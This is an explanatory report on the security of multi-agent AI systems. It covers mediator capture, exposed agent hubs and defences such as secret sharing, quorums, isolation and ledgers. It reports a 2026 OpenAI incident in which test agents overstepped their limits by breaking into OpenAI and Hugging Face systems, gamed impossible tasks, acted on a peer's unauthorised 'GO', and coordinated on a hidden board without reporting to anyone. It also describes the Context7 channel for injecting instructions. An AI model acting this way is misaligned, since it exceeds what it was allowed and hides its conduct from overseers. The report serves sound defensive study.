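In the hotel example, an honest mediator never tells both agents to dare, and picks each of the other three outcomes a third of the time. An agent told to dare knows that the other has been told to yield, so daring gives it a payoff of 7 and yielding would give it 6. An agent told to yield knows that the other is equally likely to yield or dare, so yielding gives it 4 on average and daring would give it 3.5. Both agents therefore do best by obeying, and each can expect (6 + 7 + 2)/3 = 5, which is more than the 4.67 they could expect without the mediator.

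Now suppose that with probability *q* an attacker has captured the mediator and tells both agents to dare. The agents know *q*, but they can't tell whether the mediator is captured this time.

An agent told to yield can be sure that the mediator is honest, so it still obeys. An agent told to dare faces two possibilities. With probability (1 − *q*)/3, an honest mediator has chosen it as the one to dare, and obeying gains it 1 (7 instead of 6). With probability *q*, the mediator is captured, and obeying costs it 2 (0 instead of 2). Obeying is worthwhile as long as

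(1 − *q*)/3 ≥ 2*q*, which means *q* ≤ 1/7.

If both agents always obey, each gets 5 on average from an honest mediator and nothing from a captured one, so it expects 5(1 − *q*). That falls below 14/3 once *q* is greater than 1/15. The table shows what happens around these two thresholds:

| Chance of capture, *q* | Told to dare: payoff from daring | Told to dare: payoff from yielding | Average payoff if both always obey |
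|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7.00 | 6.00 | 5.00 |
| 1/15 (6.7%) | 5.76 | 5.29 | 4.67 |
| 1/10 (10%) | 5.25 | 5.00 | 4.50 |
| 1/7 (14.3%) | 4.67 | 4.67 | 4.29 |
| 1/5 (20%) | 4.00 | 4.29 | 4.00 |

Between 1/15 and 1/7, both agents would be better off if they abandoned the mediator together, but neither gains by ignoring it alone, because the other is still following it.

Counting collisions would not reveal the problem either. When *q* is 10%, both agents dare 10% of the time, compared with 11% without a mediator, so the mediator appears to have reduced conflict. But the agents earn less, because they share the rooms evenly only 30% of the time instead of 44%.

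If the two agents compared their recommendations, they would detect the capture immediately, because an honest mediator never tells both to dare. But they would also learn when both had been told to yield, and each would then be tempted to dare. The recommendations therefore have to stay private for an honest mediator's advice to be worth following, which also keeps the agents from noticing the attack.

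The thresholds depend on the assumptions that the agents play once, care only about their average payoff, can't talk to each other, and know both the payoffs and *q*, and that the attacker always tells both agents to dare. The least realistic assumption is probably that the agents know *q*. Agents that wrongly believe the mediator is always honest will obey it at any value of *q*, because they take a recommendation to dare as proof that the other agent will yield.

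### Four exposed hubs

Security researchers have documented several hubs that an attacker could have used, or did use, to reach many agents or their developers. In three of the four cases below, there is no public evidence that an attacker exploited the weakness. In the fourth, attackers released malicious code, reportedly to steal credentials rather than to mislead agents.

Smithery is a registry that also hosts MCP servers for their developers. In June 2025, the security company GitGuardian found that a badly configured submission could expose files on the machine where Smithery built the servers. One file contained a login token that was meant only to give access to stored server software, but it also gave control of more than 3,000 hosted applications, most of them MCP servers. An intruder with the token could have changed the results those servers returned to agents and collected the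 keys users sent with their requests.

GitGuardian showed that it could run code on a hosted server and read an access key from incoming traffic. It reported the flaw on 13 June, and Smithery replaced the token the next day and completed the fix on 15 June. GitGuardian estimates that an attacker could have reached the secrets of thousands of clients, but it found no evidence that anyone else had used the flaw. French (2025), in *Smithery.ai fixes path traversal flaw that exposed 3,000 MCP servers*, also reports no sign of malicious use.

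Because the servers relied on a shared hub, one token with too much access put thousands of them at risk, but replacing it protected them all within a day. If 3,000 developers had each run their own server with the same flaw, an attacker would have had to break into the servers one by one, but many of the developers might never have installed a fix.

Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, did not properly restrict access to its database, according to Wiz's *Hacking Moltbook*. Anyone on the internet could read and write to it without logging in, as Fortune (2026) also reported. The database held login keys for 1.5 million agents, so an intruder could have posted as any of them, including the most popular. An intruder could also have rewritten posts that thousands of agents were reading and added instructions to them.

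The write access makes Moltbook the clearest example of a hub that an attacker could have used to broadcast to agents. The known use of that access is much more limited. Wiz, a security company, changed one post to confirm that it could. Moltbook closed the last gap about three hours after Wiz first made contact on 31 January 2026. Wiz reports no malicious edits, but says the exposure raises doubts about all the platform's posts, votes and reputation scores from that period. At least one other researcher had found the same fault independently, so attackers could have found it too.

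About 17,000 people owned the 1.5 million agents, an average of 88 each, so far fewer users were at risk than agents. The platform couldn't tell whether an "agent" was an AI or a person running a script, and many of the accounts may not have been reading posts.

Context7 is an MCP server that gives coding assistants up-to-date documentation for software libraries. It let a library's maintainers add instructions for AI assistants and passed these on unfiltered. Infosecurity Magazine's *ContextCrush Flaw Exposes AI Development Tools to Attacks* reports Noma Labs' finding that a malicious maintainer could use this feature to send harmful instructions through a channel the assistants trusted. The National Vulnerability Database's *CVE-2026-75130 Detail* lists versions up to 2.1.2 as affected.

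Context7 was designed to deliver text from outside contributors, so an attacker would not have had to break into it. The package had more than 8 million downloads, but a malicious maintainer would presumably have reached only assistants that looked up that maintainer's library. PointGuard AI's *ContextCrush Flaw Turns AI Documentation Into Malicious Instructions* reports that Upstash, the company behind Context7, added filtering, and that no exploitation had been confirmed when the researchers disclosed the flaw.

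LiteLLM is a gateway that lets software use hundreds of language models. On 24 March 2026, attackers published two malicious versions of it on PyPI, the Python package registry. FutureSearch's *litellm 1.82.8 Supply Chain Attack on PyPI (March 2026)* (2026) reports that the code stole credentials and spread to machines managed by Kubernetes.

An agent's requests and the model's replies both pass through a gateway, so malicious code there could in principle alter what the agent reads or does. This attack did compromise a hub, but the published descriptions concern stolen credentials, and it is not known to have misdirected any agents.

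LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) says the malicious versions were available for about 40 minutes, but NHS Digital's *LiteLLM PyPI Package Compromise* (2026) says PyPI quarantined the package about three hours after the upload. If every user installed the package once a week, at times spread evenly over the week, 40 minutes would expose about 0.4% of them and three hours about 1.8%. A hub's total number of users is therefore a poor measure of how many users a short compromise reaches.

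The attack did not affect users of LiteLLM's official Docker image, a ready-made package of the software, because its list of dependencies was fixed in advance. LiteLLM believes that the attackers got in through Trivy, a security scanner that it used while building its releases. Agents can therefore share a point of failure outside their own design. Two companies might use different orchestrators and registries but depend on the same gateway, and therefore on the scanner used to build it.

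### An improvised message board at OpenAI

A shared message board can influence agents even if no outsider has tampered with it. In July 2026, OpenAI models taking cybersecurity tests broke into parts of OpenAI's own research systems and those of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) says no human directed the break-ins. The agents were supposed to work separately, but they had begun leaving notes for one another on an internal service meant to supply software packages.

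Many of the agents in this incident had test tasks that seemed impossible and were looking for ways to cheat, so this was not a case of an attacker misleading honest agents. It is still the best-documented example of how a shared board can change the behaviour of the agents that read it.

OpenAI let two staff members of METR, which evaluates AI models, and the chief scientist of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, examine the records. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) report in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that about 1,200 agents sent more than 70,000 messages and files through the main board between 8 and 13 July. Within three hours of the first message, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages. About 700 agents eventually took part in the attack on Hugging Face.

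Participation in the attack rose after one agent announced on 11 July that it had found a way to get data from Hugging Face's servers. About 20% of the agents active on the board were involved before the announcement, and during the peak more than 90% of the 533 active agents joined.

The 90% figure does not mean that a message board will sway nine out of ten agents, because only a small share of the tens of thousands of agents OpenAI launched ever used the board. Those that did were often the ones most inclined to cheat. OpenAI found that 93% of the tasks discussed on the board came from a set of 198 that none of its models had ever solved, although these made up only 22% of the test. Nobody ran the same agents without a board for comparison, so it is unclear how much the board influenced them and how much they would have tried anyway.

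The records of individual agents give more direct evidence. One agent wanted to run code on Hugging Face's systems but paused, reasoning that its user had not authorised it to harm real infrastructure. Another agent taking the same test, which had no authority to approve anything, then posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline. The first agent wrote in its reasoning, "Wow crucial: GO authorization arrived!" and carried on.

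Most agents joined the attack to get information, not because another agent had told them to. Wijk and colleagues had a model label the reasons given by 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour, allowing several reasons for each. The model labelled 97 as seeking information about the program that would score their answers, 25 as following an assignment from another agent or a division of labour, and 21 as trying to help their peers. The investigators did not check these labels carefully, but the results suggest that the board influenced agents mainly by sharing what others had discovered and making the attack look useful.

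Some of what the agents learned from the board was wrong. Many had already obtained the correct answer by cheating and could have submitted it for full marks. But some had read a paper about the test and concluded that the scoring program would also check how they got the answer. They shared this on the board, and hundreds of agents spent days trying to get around a check that OpenAI's version of the test did not include. No attacker caused this correlated failure. Agents working alone might have made the same mistake, but the board helped turn it into a joint effort.

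Agents also used the board to recruit volunteers for experiments that could ruin the volunteers' own tasks but might produce information useful to the group. One volunteer still had a large working budget left and hesitated to end its run early. Other agents told it to go ahead, and it agreed, partly because it thought it had already spoiled its task.

Some agents refused to take part, and the board could restrain behaviour as well as encourage it. For example, one agent asked the others for consent to email a dataset's owner and request access, then dropped the idea when another agent vetoed it. But Wijk and colleagues found that ethical concerns rarely changed what agents did. Only three to six agents considered reporting the activity to a person, and none did.

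Nobody controlled who could post under which name. On 13 July, one agent admitted that it had accidentally posted as another and triggered an unwanted action. Agents then began signing important messages cryptographically. By the end of that day, at least 19 had published keys, and together they had sent 429 signed messages. At least one agent seems to have acted on a signed message without checking the signature. A valid signature also did not give a fellow test-taker the authority to approve an attack.

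These findings are somewhat uncertain. The investigators had six days at OpenAI and relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol to read the records, although agents running that model had taken part in the incident. They say the model made errors and often adopted the viewpoint of the agents it was reviewing. OpenAI could also remove non-public information from their report, though the investigators say they noted any important removals.

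### Training agents to distrust such messages

OpenAI thinks legitimate training led some of its models to communicate through improvised channels. It trains its models to share work through an official collaboration tool, and some apparently learned that cooperating with other agents is useful even without the tool. According to OpenAI's technical report, the overall rate of unauthorised communication stayed roughly constant during one of the training runs for the main model, but serious cases, such as sharing data with other agents, became much more common.

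In response, OpenAI is building training tasks that teach models to distrust unauthorised instructions and to keep to their original task when they meet "persuasive peers". It also plans more training and testing to make agents resist manipulation through unverified channels. The August reports describe this work but give no results.

The training has to teach an agent which messages carry authority, because an agent that ignored all its peers would be useless in a team. The "GO" message was easy to reject on that basis because it came through a channel that OpenAI had never approved. Instructions from a captured mediator are harder to reject because they arrive through the approved channel.

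### When the faulty agent is at the top

The damage a faulty agent does also depends on its position in the network. In *Isolation as a First-Class Principle for LLM-Agent System Safety*, a survey of research on agent security, Jing, Hu and colleagues (2026) conclude that the network's structure, its routing rules and any shared memory determine how fast a compromise spreads and how hard it is to contain. They cite, among other work, 2024 experiments on faulty agents by Jen-tse Huang and colleagues, and *NetSafe*, by Yu and colleagues, on the shape of agent networks. In their discussion, they give no measurements from these experiments and do not say whether the agent at the top of a hierarchy was ever the faulty one.

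The choice of which agent to make faulty can greatly change the result. Suppose an orchestrator has nine workers who each do a ninth of the job, and that a faulty worker ruins only its own share while a faulty orchestrator ruins everything. Experimenters who make only workers faulty will measure a loss of about 11%. If they instead choose the faulty agent at random from all ten, the average loss is 20%, and half of it comes from the one trial in ten in which the orchestrator is faulty. A hierarchy can therefore look robust in tests only because the experimenters never corrupted the orchestrator.

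Liang and colleagues' experiments on attacks through messages only partly fill this gap, because the central agent relayed an instruction from elsewhere but the attacker did not control it from the start. Paul and Nandy attacked an orchestrator's coordination, but they measured how often the attack worked, not how many other agents went wrong as a result.

The OpenAI incident gives a rough idea of how far one coordinator's influence can extend. An agent that called itself PHASEONE[big] took over the notes of the agent that had started the main board, then began assigning work to others. While it was active, it sent about 10% of all the assignments on the board. Many agents that accepted its assignments passed on parts of the work. In a random sample of 30 agents, Wijk and colleagues found that 9 had received an assignment that could be traced back to PHASEONE[big]. Nobody had appointed it,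 and the other agents were free to ignore it. An official orchestrator, whose workers are built to follow its assignments, would probably reach far more of them.

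## Reducing reliance on a single trusted hub

Once an intruder controls the conference's mediator and its real keys, checking signatures no longer helps. The agents can still work out the plan among themselves, look for outside evidence, or limit which actions the mediator's advice can trigger. These defenses require extra messages, model calls or time, and sometimes the agents lose part of the coordination they wanted from the mediator.

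Agents can lose little when they stop using a suspect mediator. In the two-agent hotel game, a pair that does so earns about 7% less than it would with an honest mediator. With 400 agents and two hotels, the loss could be much greater.

### Replacing a mediator with messages

A mediator that only combines the agents' inputs with random numbers has no information of its own, so the agents can do its calculation together. In *Distributed Computing Meets Game Theory*, Abraham, Dolev and colleagues (2006) worked out when this gives the same result as a trusted mediator, even if some of the agents misbehave.

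The hard part is keeping each agent's recommendation private, as the hotel game requires. The agents do this with secret sharing, which splits a number into pieces that reveal nothing about it until enough of them are combined.

Suppose an agent wants to share the number 5 secretly among four agents. It picks a random line whose height at zero is 5, such as *y* = 5 + 3*x*, and gives each agent one of the line's heights at 1, 2, 3 and 4, which are 8, 11, 14 and 17. Any two agents can combine their points to find the line and recover the 5. One agent alone learns nothing about the number, provided the arithmetic uses remainders after division by a prime number, as real systems do.

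To replace the mediator, every agent shares its request, a random number and a secret mask in this way. The agents then carry out the mediator's calculation on the shares, exchanging more messages where a step requires it. The calculation adds each agent's mask to its recommendation, leaving the agents with shares of the masked recommendations. When they pool these shares, they all see the masked recommendations, but each can unmask only its own. The outcome depends on everyone's random numbers, so no single agent can choose it.

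### How many bad agents a group can tolerate

The theory allows for two kinds of misbehaviour. Up to *k* agents may collude for their own gain, and the others know their payoffs. Up to *t* more may do anything, including acting against their own interests. An arrangement is *k*-resilient if no group of up to *k* agents can gain by departing from it together. It is *t*-immune if nothing that *t* agents do can leave the others worse off. A (*k*, *t*)-robust arrangement is *t*-immune and stays *k*-resilient whatever the *t* agents do.

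Abraham, Dolev and Halpern (2007), in *Lower Bounds on Implementing Robust and Resilient Mediators*, set out how large the group must be. The number of agents, *n*, depends on what else they have available:

| Size of group | What the agents need besides private channels | Match to the mediator | Fewest agents if *k* = 0, *t* = 1 | Fewest agents if *k* = 1, *t* = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *n* > 3*k* + 3*t* | Nothing | Exact, in a bounded time | 4 | 7 |
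| *n* > 2*k* + 3*t* | Known payoffs and a way to punish cheats | Exact, but only the average time is finite | 4 | 6 |
| *n* > 2*k* + 2*t* | A way to broadcast to everyone | Approximate | 3 | 5 |
| *n* > *k* + 3*t* | Cryptography | Approximate | 4 | 5 |
| *n* > *k* + *t* | Cryptography and a trusted directory of public keys | Approximate | 2 | 3 |

"Approximate" means that an agent might gain by cheating, but only by an amount the designers can make as small as they like. A punishment is an action the remaining agents can take that leaves the cheaters worse off than if they had cooperated.

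The line from the earlier example shows why handling one arbitrary agent takes a group of four. Suppose the fourth agent reports 20 instead of 17. The other three points still lie on one line, and no other line passes through three of the four points, so the honest agents can recover the 5 and identify the liar. With only three agents, and the third reporting 20 instead of 14, every pair of points gives a different line. The agents can tell that somebody lied, but not who. Real protocols also need checks for an agent that hands out inconsistent shares.

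For the conference's 400 agents, the strictest condition holds as long as no more than 133 of them misbehave. An intruder would have to take over at least 134 agents before the guarantee no longer applied, whereas previously taking over one mediator was enough.

Abraham and colleagues proved that the limits in the table are tight, meaning that for any group size at or below a limit, there is a game in which messages cannot replace the mediator under that row's conditions. Messages may still be enough in other games. The two agents in the hotel game are too few for the first row even with *t* = 0 and *k* = 1, but they could use cryptography to get very close to the mediator's result.

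### What the replacement costs

A mediator serving 400 agents needs 400 connections, while a private channel between every pair of agents would require 79,800. The calculation also takes longer when more of its steps must run in sequence. The 2006 results also rely on messages arriving on a known schedule. On the internet they often don't, so an agent that seems to be refusing to answer may only be slow. Later research, including *Lower Bounds Implementing Mediators in Asynchronous Systems* (2021), covers networks without such a schedule.

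Abraham and colleagues concede that, in the last row of the table, they have moved the agents' trust from the mediator to the key directory. They think people may find a directory more trustworthy than an intermediary and easier to work with. But an intruder who controlled the directory could hand out false keys, so the directory would be a hub too.

Only some hubs are replaceable in this way. The conference agents already have their travellers' preferences, which are most of what the mediator needs. A registry, however, supplies facts from outside the group, such as which hotel agents exist. If none of the orchestrators has those facts, exchanging messages won't produce them.

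### When honest agents make the same mistake

The theorems don't require bad agents to fail independently, and they hold even if all *t* of them conspire. But they do require the number of bad agents to stay at or below *t*, which is hard to guarantee for language models. If four agents run the same model and read the same planted sentence, it may mislead all four.

The calculation can run in ordinary software, which can't be manipulated with persuasive text. But a misled model can still submit a false request or ignore the recommendation it gets. The problem is worse when the agents have to judge something, such as whether a plan is safe, because the models' opinions then determine the result.

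He and Yu (2026), in *The Honest Quorum Problem*, adapt the classical conditions to this case. Suppose *N* agents check a room plan and nobody acts on it until *q* of them have approved. An attacker controls up to *f* of the checkers. Up to *e* honest checkers may approve the same bad plan by mistake, and up to *u* may fail to approve a good one. The threshold then has to satisfy three conditions:

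- *q* > *f* + *e*, so that a bad plan cannot pass
- *q* > (*N* + *f*)/2, so that two conflicting plans cannot both pass
- *q* ≤ *N* − *f* − *u*, so that a good plan can pass

With ten checkers, *f* = 1, *e* = 5 and *u* = 2, only a threshold of seven works. If *e* rises to 6, a safe threshold would be at least eight, but a good plan is guaranteed only seven approvals. If one planted sentence could fool all nine honest checkers, even requiring a unanimous vote would not be safe.

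Adding more copies of the same model does not help. If a shared cause brings approvals of a bad plan up to the threshold, the plan passes at least as often as that cause occurs. He and Yu also prove that counting votes alone can never guarantee a correct decision. The system needs support from outside the vote, such as a reliable test of the plan or a justified limit on *e*.

Someone has to estimate *e* and *u* by testing the checkers on cases with known answers. He and Yu suggest repeating the tests about every 30 days, and immediately if any model changes. The tests could easily underestimate *e*, because an attacker will look for the rare cases that fool many checkers, and a sample of ordinary cases contains few of those.

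Voting quickly loses its benefit when agents' errors share a cause. Suppose each of three agents is wrong 10% of the time, and the group fails when at least two are wrong. If their errors are independent, the group fails about 2.8% of the time. If half of each agent's errors come from a cause they all share, it fails about 5.7% of the time, and if all of them do, it fails 10% of the time. *More Agents, More Reliable?* (2026), which analyses failures in this way, also includes the chance that the component combining the answers fails. Adding agents cannot reduce that chance, so a vote counter can also be a hub.

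### How often different models fail together

Buying models from several companies should in principle make their errors less alike. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, tested 67 models from 21 providers. Every model was wrong on 17 of 330 mathematics questions (5.2%), so no method that picks one of the models' answers, such as voting, could have scored above 94.8%. A statistical model based on how often pairs of models failed together had predicted that all of them would fail on 2.3% of questions, so pairwise tests can make a group look safer than it is. Seventeen questions is a small number, however, and errors in the answer key could explain a few of these failures.

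A majority vote can be less accurate than a single model. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), the majority answer of 15 models was right 84.3% of the time, while the best single model was right 90.5% of the time. At least one model answered correctly on 98.4% of the questions. But when models were wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average, so the majority answer was often that same error.

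It is less clear how much the choice of provider matters. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models from the same developer make substantially more similar errors, and that more accurate models do too. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026), which studied models that judge other models' answers, found that judges from different providers were about as correlated as judges from the same one. In Chen's tests, the average correlation on a mix of benchmarks was 0.53 within a model family and 0.46 across families. A second provider probably helps a little, but it adds much less than an independent opinion would.

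Voting can still be useful. *LLMs as a Jury* (2026) used agreement among different models to choose from 12 answers written by one model. On every benchmark with room for improvement, this beat the other selection methods that had no access to the correct answers. The paper attributes the gain to the models making different errors. Chen likewise found that a varied group did better than a uniform one of similar quality.

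These tests measured how often models happen to make the same mistake on exam-style questions and comparisons of answers, with no attacker involved. Shared errors could be considerably more common under attack, because an attacker who can test false registry entries on several popular models before publishing can choose one that fools them all.

### Getting language models to agree

Even when models don't share the same mistakes, a group of them may fail to agree. In *Can AI Agents Agree?*, Berdoz, Rugli and Wattenhofer (2026) asked groups of 4, 8 or 16 agents to agree on a number between 0 and 50 that one of them had started with. No agent was hostile or had a reason to prefer any particular number. The groups succeeded in only 41.6% of 600 runs, and most of the failed runs ran out of time.

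Qwen3-14B, the larger of the two models, succeeded in 67.4% of its runs, and Qwen3-8B succeeded in 15.8%. Telling Qwen3-14B that hostile agents might be present cut its success rate from 75.4% to 59.1%, even though there were none. When Berdoz and colleagues did add hostile agents, those agents mostly prevented agreement and rarely steered the group to an invalid number.

Both models are small, so more capable ones may do much better. But when no agents were hostile, a few lines of ordinary code could have solved the task, for instance by adopting the lowest number anyone proposed. Developers have fault-tolerant protocols for the version with hostile agents. It seems sensible to let models form judgements and use such software to count them and reach agreement.

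Discussion can also spread errors. *Network Topology Does Not Matter* (2026) found that some groups of small models reached confident agreement on false claims, and that the pattern of connections between them was a poor predictor of their final conclusions. This is in some tension with Jing and colleagues' view that a network's structure determines how fast a compromise spreads, but both may be right, since structure could affect the speed without much affecting the outcome.

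Lee, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Multi-Agent LLMs under Byzantine Faults*, tested a way for agents to consult one another without being misled. Each agent scores the others' answers itself, discards some of those it rates below its own, and uses the rest to revise its answer. The test groups had seven agents: four strong, two weak and one hostile. The hostile agent always claimed to be completely confident. The table shows the accuracy of the four strong agents when everyone could talk to everyone:

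| Task | Method | Before discussion | After discussion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 mathematics problems | Trusting stated confidence | 81% | 50% |
| 100 mathematics problems | Scoring answers oneself | 81% | 78% |
| 30 commonsense questions | Trusting stated confidence | 85% | 17% |
| 30 commonsense questions | Scoring answers oneself | 83% | 82% |

A single lying agent was enough to ruin the method that relied on stated confidence. Scoring the answers prevented nearly all of that damage, but the strong agents would have done at least as well by ignoring the other agents. The weak agents improved from 26% to 34% in mathematics and from 77% to 80% on the commonsense questions.

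The method takes *n*(1 + 2*T*) model calls for *n* agents and *T* rounds of discussion. Seven agents and two rounds therefore take 35 calls, compared with seven if each agent answers once without discussion. The method also depends on agents being able to judge the answers they see. That is reasonable for a mathematics problem, but a conference agent cannot score a private recommendation whose merit depends on what the mediator told everyone else.

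*Byzantine-Robust Decentralized Coordination of LLM Agents* (2025) describes a system with no leader, in which separate evaluator agents do the scoring. Its tests include evaluators that collude with hostile agents by giving them full marks and everyone else zero. This is a fair test because the system relies on evaluators instead of a leader.

### Asking several registries

An orchestrator looking for a hotel agent could query three registries and accept only cards that at least two of them return. If an intruder has an independent 1% chance of controlling each registry, the chance of controlling two or more is about 0.03%. An orchestrator that accepted a card from any of the three would be more exposed to fake cards than with a single registry, because the chance that at least one is compromised is about 3%. But it would also be much harder to hide a genuine hotel agent from it, since the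 intruder would have to remove the agent's card from all three.

The queries can run at the same time, so they take only as long as the slowest registry. A bigger drawback is that the two-registry rule excludes small operators who list their agents in only one place. The calculation also assumes that the registries are separate. If two of them copy their entries from the third, or all three run on the same hosting service, one break-in may be enough to defeat the rule. Checking several registries also doesn't catch an operator who submits the same exaggerated card to all of them.

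### Checking advice against outside evidence

Evidence from outside the hub is more useful than another opinion based on the same information. When the mediator recommends a hotel, an agent can ask that hotel how many rooms are left before it commits. After booking, it can confirm the reservation at an address it did not get from the mediator. If an intruder sent all 400 guests to one hotel, the agents would discover the problem once the hotel filled up. These checks would require a few hundred extra requests.

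Agents can also compare their recommendations after they have all acted, when secrecy no longer matters. In the two-agent hotel game, this would expose a mediator that had told both agents to dare, too late for that booking but in time to protect the next one. The mediator would have to sign its recommendations so that neither agent could invent one.

An agent can do this only if it can see signs that a recommendation is wrong. If the intruder had favoured one hotel only slightly, each agent would have received a plausible recommendation and a real room, and the bias might have shown up only across hundreds of bookings.

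### Limiting what a recommendation can set in motion

A takeover of the mediator may go unnoticed, but agents can make it less profitable. Ordinary software can cap what an agent spends when it follows the mediator's advice and limit the agent to hotels the traveller has approved. These limits do little harm when the advice is honest, although a strict price cap will occasionally rule out the only room left.

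The agents can also act in stages. Suppose 20 of the 400 book first, and the rest wait until the hotels have confirmed those rooms. Groups of 40, 80, 160 and 100 then follow in the same way, with four pauses in total. A mediator that gives bad advice from the start harms only 20 travellers. But an intruder could wait for the group of 160 before giving bad advice, so the largest group determines the worst case. Equal groups of 20 would limit the worst case to 20 travellers, but would need 19 pauses, during which other customers might take the rooms.

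### Isolation, stopping and undoing

A compromised hub does less harm if it cannot reach everything an agent knows or can do. Jing and colleagues identify five boundaries where developers can enforce separation: between the user and the agent, the agent and its tools, its decisions and its actions, one agent and another, and the whole system and its surroundings. Based on their reading of the research rather than a measured comparison, they suggest that divided memory, separate permissions and network monitoring may remain effective for longer than general prompt filtering.

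If the conference agents keep separate notes, a false note about one hotel misleads only the agent that holds it, but each agent has to find out for itself that another hotel has closed for repairs. A company might let the agents share facts, each with an expiry date, but keep instructions out of the shared memory.

Separation also makes recovery easier. Jing and colleagues point out that undoing a compromise is much harder once agents share memory. Cutting off the mediator stops new bad advice, but agents may have copied the old advice into their own notes or passed it on. To clean up, an operator needs a record of which agents received the advice and what they did because of it.

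Some actions can be reversed. An agent can reserve a room without paying, or at a rate with free cancellation, and cancel if the mediator turns out to be compromised. The flexible rate usually costs more, so the traveller is in effect buying insurance. A passport number can't be taken back once it is sent, so the agent should first confirm the request through a source other than the mediator.

An emergency stop is also a hub, because whoever can halt every agent at once can disrupt the whole conference. It is safer if it can only pause actions and revoke permissions, and if someone else must approve a restart.

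### A shared ledger in place of a trusted operator

*BlockA2A* (Zou, Liu and colleagues, 2025) proposes replacing the trusted operator with a blockchain, a record that many computers keep jointly so that no single one can quietly rewrite it. Agents get identifiers that don't depend on a central authority. The blockchain stores cryptographic fingerprints of their tasks, inputs, outputs and state changes. Smart contracts, which are programs that run on the blockchain, control what each agent may access. The Defense Orchestration Engine flags suspicious agents, halts their work and revokes their permissions.

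Zou and colleagues built a version for A2A and report that it defended against several kinds of attack and that most critical security operations took less than a second. That delay would hardly matter in a hotel booking, but it could add up in a job with hundreds of messages if each one needed a check. They describe the paper as a position paper under active development.

A ledger would be most useful after a compromise. If a mediator's recommendations were recorded on it, an intruder could not erase them later, and the operator would have the record needed for the clean-up. But the ledger would preserve false recommendations as well as true ones so, like a card signature, it would not show that the content is true.

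The BlockA2A paper claims that its design "eliminates centralized trust bottlenecks", which goes too far because a shared ledger is itself shared infrastructure. Keeping copies on many computers protects against an intruder who controls a few of them, but all the computers run the same contracts, so one programming error could compromise every agent's permissions at once. The engine that can instantly revoke permissions would also be an attractive target. Someone must have the power to correct a faulty contract, and an intruder could steal that power.

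An attacker has to corrupt a large part of a network to falsify a distributed ledger, whereas a single stolen key may be enough to falsify an ordinary registry. Whether this protection is worth the extra complexity depends on who would otherwise run the hub. Rival hotel chains that refuse to let any one of them keep the records have more use for a ledger than a single company does.

### Who is in a position to act

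Many of these defences require cooperation. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, August 2026), a framework written for the Australian government, sorts deployments by how much governance the agents share. Under singular governance, one organisation controls every agent. Under federated governance, several organisations share an environment and agree on its rules. In open environments, agents interact over public infrastructure with no central authority.

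The framework advises an organisation to work out which of these settings it is in, choose controls to match, and recognise the limits of its own control. A hotel company can divide its agents' memory and install an emergency stop without asking anyone. A booking marketplace would need its members' agreement to replace the mediator with a joint calculation or to require them all to sign their recommendations. In an open environment, nobody can make registries independent of one another.

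Reid and colleagues base the framework on existing research and consultation with industry. It is a guide to choosing controls, not a trial of their effectiveness. They list gaps in the evidence among the open problems and warn that some oversight methods rely on features of current models that may not last.

The traveller's orchestrator mostly works in the open environment, so it is left with the defences its developer can build alone. It can query more than one registry, cap the payment, choose a refundable rate and confirm the room with the hotel.
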